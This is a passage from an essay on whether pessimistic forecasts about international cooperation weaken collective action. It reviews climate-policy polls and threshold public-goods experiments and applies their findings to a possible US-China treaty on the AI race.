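In surveys on climate policy, by contrast, most people wanted their country to act regardless of what other countries did. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) analyzed a 2009 poll in the United States and 12 European countries. Respondents chose whether a country should make the greatest effort it can against climate change, however little others do, or merely match what others do. On average, 79% chose the greatest effort. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the other countries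 reached an agreement, and only 8% wanted it to act only if there was an agreement.

Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 American adults what the United States should do if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100 (a large American increase) to 100 (a large American cut). The average was 53 if other countries kept their use the same, 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. If other countries burned more, the average did not fall. Of the respondents, 55% gave the same answer in every scenario, 23% consistently followed the other countries, and 5% consistently did the opposite.

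If people think about AI in the same way, telling voters that China will refuse to cooperate should reduce support for a treaty only slightly, and telling them that China is willing could increase it. The respondents didn't have to give anything up to back their answers, but people in the World Bank poll who expected action to raise energy prices supported acting alone at least as much as people who didn't expect this. The American sample had about twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but both groups reacted to other countries in much the same way.

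A more serious problem is that the two issues differ in how much a country loses by acting alone. A country that burns less coal gets cleaner air even if no other country follows, and its rivals do not become much more powerful as a result, so the loss in the earlier model is small. Bessent and Amodei think the loss would be very large for AI, and voters who agreed with them might insist that other countries act too.

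*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries that tested whether a foreign government's public pledge increases support for ambitious climate action. Only unconditional pledges increased support. An offer to pause AI development if China does the same might therefore reassure Chinese officials without increasing Chinese public support for a pause. In a study by Naso, Theoduloz and colleagues, people contributed more to climate protection after learning about either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked contribution. The nationality of the other contributors made no difference on average.

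### Groups that share a catastrophe

In an ordinary public-goods game, each contribution helps a little. A treaty to prevent a catastrophe may instead achieve nothing unless countries do enough together. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game with this kind of threshold in 2008. Six students had €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they lost it all with a probability they knew in advance. Five of ten groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

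Pessimism is not needed to explain the failures at 10%. A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps €20, while a player who gives nothing keeps €36 on average even if the group fails. At 90%, a player who gives nothing keeps only €4 on average if the group fails, so every member of the five unsuccessful groups would have been better off if the group had split the cost equally and reached the target.

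In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, negotiate in groups of ten before they paid, whereas Milinski's players could not talk to each other. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

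If all ten players buy 15 chips, each finishes with €32.50, including an endowment of €20 that nobody can spend. If nobody buys any, each finishes with €16. A player who buys none while the other nine buy 15 each saves €6 but causes the catastrophe and finishes with €22.75. So it pays to buy 15 chips if the others will, and none if they won't. This is a stag hunt, the game to which Ishual and Bagiński compared the AI race, and it can make a pessimistic forecast self-fulfilling.

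Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200. In half the groups, the size of the loss was also uncertain, between €10 and €20.

| What the players knew | Average target proposed | Average pledge per player | Average chips bought by the group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
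|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When players did not know the threshold, they pledged slightly more but bought about half as many chips as when they knew it, and most broke their pledges. When they knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but two players fell far short, and each ruined the outcome for a whole group. Questionnaire answers showed that players had used their proposals to get others to contribute.

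The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each member, and the chip pays each of them another €0.05. The group gains €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the buyer gets back only €0.20, so even a player who trusts everyone else does better by buying fewer chips.

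The public pledges coordinated players only when keeping a promise was in each player's own interest. An optimistic announcement about an AI treaty might fail for the same reason, and a pessimistic one might do no harm because cooperation would have collapsed anyway. AI seems closer to the unknown-threshold case, because nobody can say how capable a system must be before people lose control of it.

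However, groups do not need to know the threshold exactly. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted and then confirmed in the laboratory that groups succeed when the uncertainty is small enough. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, the last chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips, compared with 100 in that game. AI researchers are unlikely to narrow their uncertainty that much.

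Treaty designers can also penalize countries that stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that do not take part. Once enough countries have joined such a treaty, the rest want to join too. Negotiators could limit the computing power used to train an AI model and penalize any country that allowed more, even if nobody knew whether the limit was right. Expectations about whether other countries would join would then matter a great deal, and so would public pessimism about it.

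### Losing hope after a bad start

Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, came closer to studying hopelessness. They adapted Milinski's game for 351 students in Kunming, China, who played in groups of 3, 7 or 11 and faced a 50% risk of losing their remaining money if they missed the target. Some groups played without communicating, while in others players could anonymously answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target, and see each other's answers.

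These exchanges roughly doubled the success rate, from just over 50% to over 90% in groups of three, from above 30% to 60% in groups of seven, and from around 10% to 20% in groups of eleven. The last increase could come from one more group succeeding, since only eight groups of that size played under each condition. But two replications, one in northern China and one with volunteers from 33 nations, gave much the same results.

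Most medium-sized and large groups fell behind in the early rounds. Groups that did not communicate and failed had usually stopped contributing by the end. Groups that communicated kept contributing, and those that failed missed the target narrowly. This is good evidence that people abandon a common effort when they think it is lost, and that hearing from others who have not given up can prevent this. It is weaker evidence about the effect of pessimistic statements, because players chose their own answers and Wang and colleagues did not assign anyone to hear a hopeless forecast. Players who contributed little were also the most pessimistic, but some may have been making excuses for keeping their money.

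Fear of the danger and doubt about cooperation had different effects. When asked whether the group would lose its money if it missed the target, 60.6% of players said yes, although the true chance was 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this exaggerated fear may have helped. The silent groups never answered the question, so nobody knows whether they were less afraid. A person can be pessimistic about a danger and still hopeful about preventing it, as many signatories of the letters on AI are.

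### Gloomy messages and tedious work

The largest test of gloomy messages, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), involved 59,440 people in 63 countries. It tested eleven ways of encouraging people to act on climate change against a control text, a passage from *Great Expectations*. One was a "doom and gloom" message with frightening facts and pictures about the effects of warming.

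People who read the gloomy message were 12.1% more willing than the control group to share climate information on social media, the largest increase for any of the eleven. They could then do a more laborious task, which was to search 60 numbers on each of up to eight pages for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed. Readers of the gloomy message completed fewer pages than the control group. The message also reduced support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change.

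This result appears to fit the argument, since readers became more willing to talk and less willing to work. But the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of time or patience. After Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for completion time, some of the negative effects remained and five other messages turned out to increase planting. The gloomy text also described what warming would do, rather than claiming that nobody could stop it, so it resembles a letter about extinction more than it resembles Bessent's remark about China.

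Another of the eleven messages was hopeful and described large problems that people had solved together, such as the depletion of the ozone layer. It raised support for climate policies among people who already believed at least moderately in climate change, but it did not lead them to plant more trees, even after the adjustment for time.

Research on the antinuclear movement of the 1980s gives belief in success a larger role. In a 1987 review, the psychologist Susan Fiske reported that antinuclear activists differed from most people partly in having a stronger sense that they could influence politics. This difference would make sense if hopelessness keeps people from taking part, but activism may also give people this confidence. Kokotajlo's work on his own plan showed that not everyone needs to expect success in order to act.

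### The missing experiment on AI

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is the closest laboratory study of an AI race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but the player who chose it accumulated a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The experiment found no support for the prediction that choices would depend on these risk levels or on how willing participants were to take risks in general. Using a model, the paper attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind.

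This suggests that news about a rival may influence a racing developer more than a warning about the danger would. But the risk in this game fell only on the player who took it. If an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone, a reckless developer would also endanger a careful one, who would gain less by slowing down alone.

A 2019 survey experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, also tested messages about competition between the two countries. Most barely changed Americans' preferences, but a warning about the risks of an arms race reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. Respondents were not told whether China would cooperate, and most of them had never used anything like ChatGPT.

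No large experiment appears to have told people that the AI race cannot be stopped, or that China will or will not cooperate, and then measured their support for an agreement. Such a study should also ask respondents what they expect China to do, to check that the message changed their beliefs. It should also ask them to do something for the cause that takes effort, such as writing to a legislator, because talk and effort moved in opposite directions in the climate study.

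Polls provide a partial substitute. In April 2026, most American voters preferred stricter rules on AI even if the country might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. This resembles the unconditional answers about climate policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether they preferred national or international rules. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favored international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Chinese and American respondents may doubt that the other country would keep an agreement, or they may want their own government to decide.

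### From players to presidents

Governments often behave differently from their citizens. In nine American surveys between 2002 and 2013, about 80% of people with an opinion wanted the United States to cut its emissions regardless of what other countries did. Yet the Senate resolved in 1997 that the country should not sign a climate agreement unless developing countries also made commitments, and President George W. Bush later criticized the Kyoto Protocol partly on those grounds. Tingley and Tomz suggest that interest groups may block action, or that leaders may delay to win concessions from other countries. A minister who says that a rival will never cooperate could also be bargaining, and the rival's diplomats may well assume so.

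Other differences make cooperation between governments easier than in the laboratory. Most of these students played anonymously with strangers and could not punish anyone who broke a promise. Governments know who their rivals are, deal with them for decades and can inspect, retaliate or impose sanctions. An agreement between the United States and China would also need only two main participants, and in Kunming the smallest groups did best.

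The difference in stakes, however, suggests that expectations would matter more to governments than to players in these games. Barrett and Dannenberg made sure that no student could leave with less money than he or she had brought. A player who cooperated alone lost a few euros, and the others gained no power over her. A government that expects its rival to use advanced AI against it has far more to lose, so it will probably need to be more confident than a student that the other side will cooperate before it does so itself. Public statements are only one influence on a government's expectations, though.
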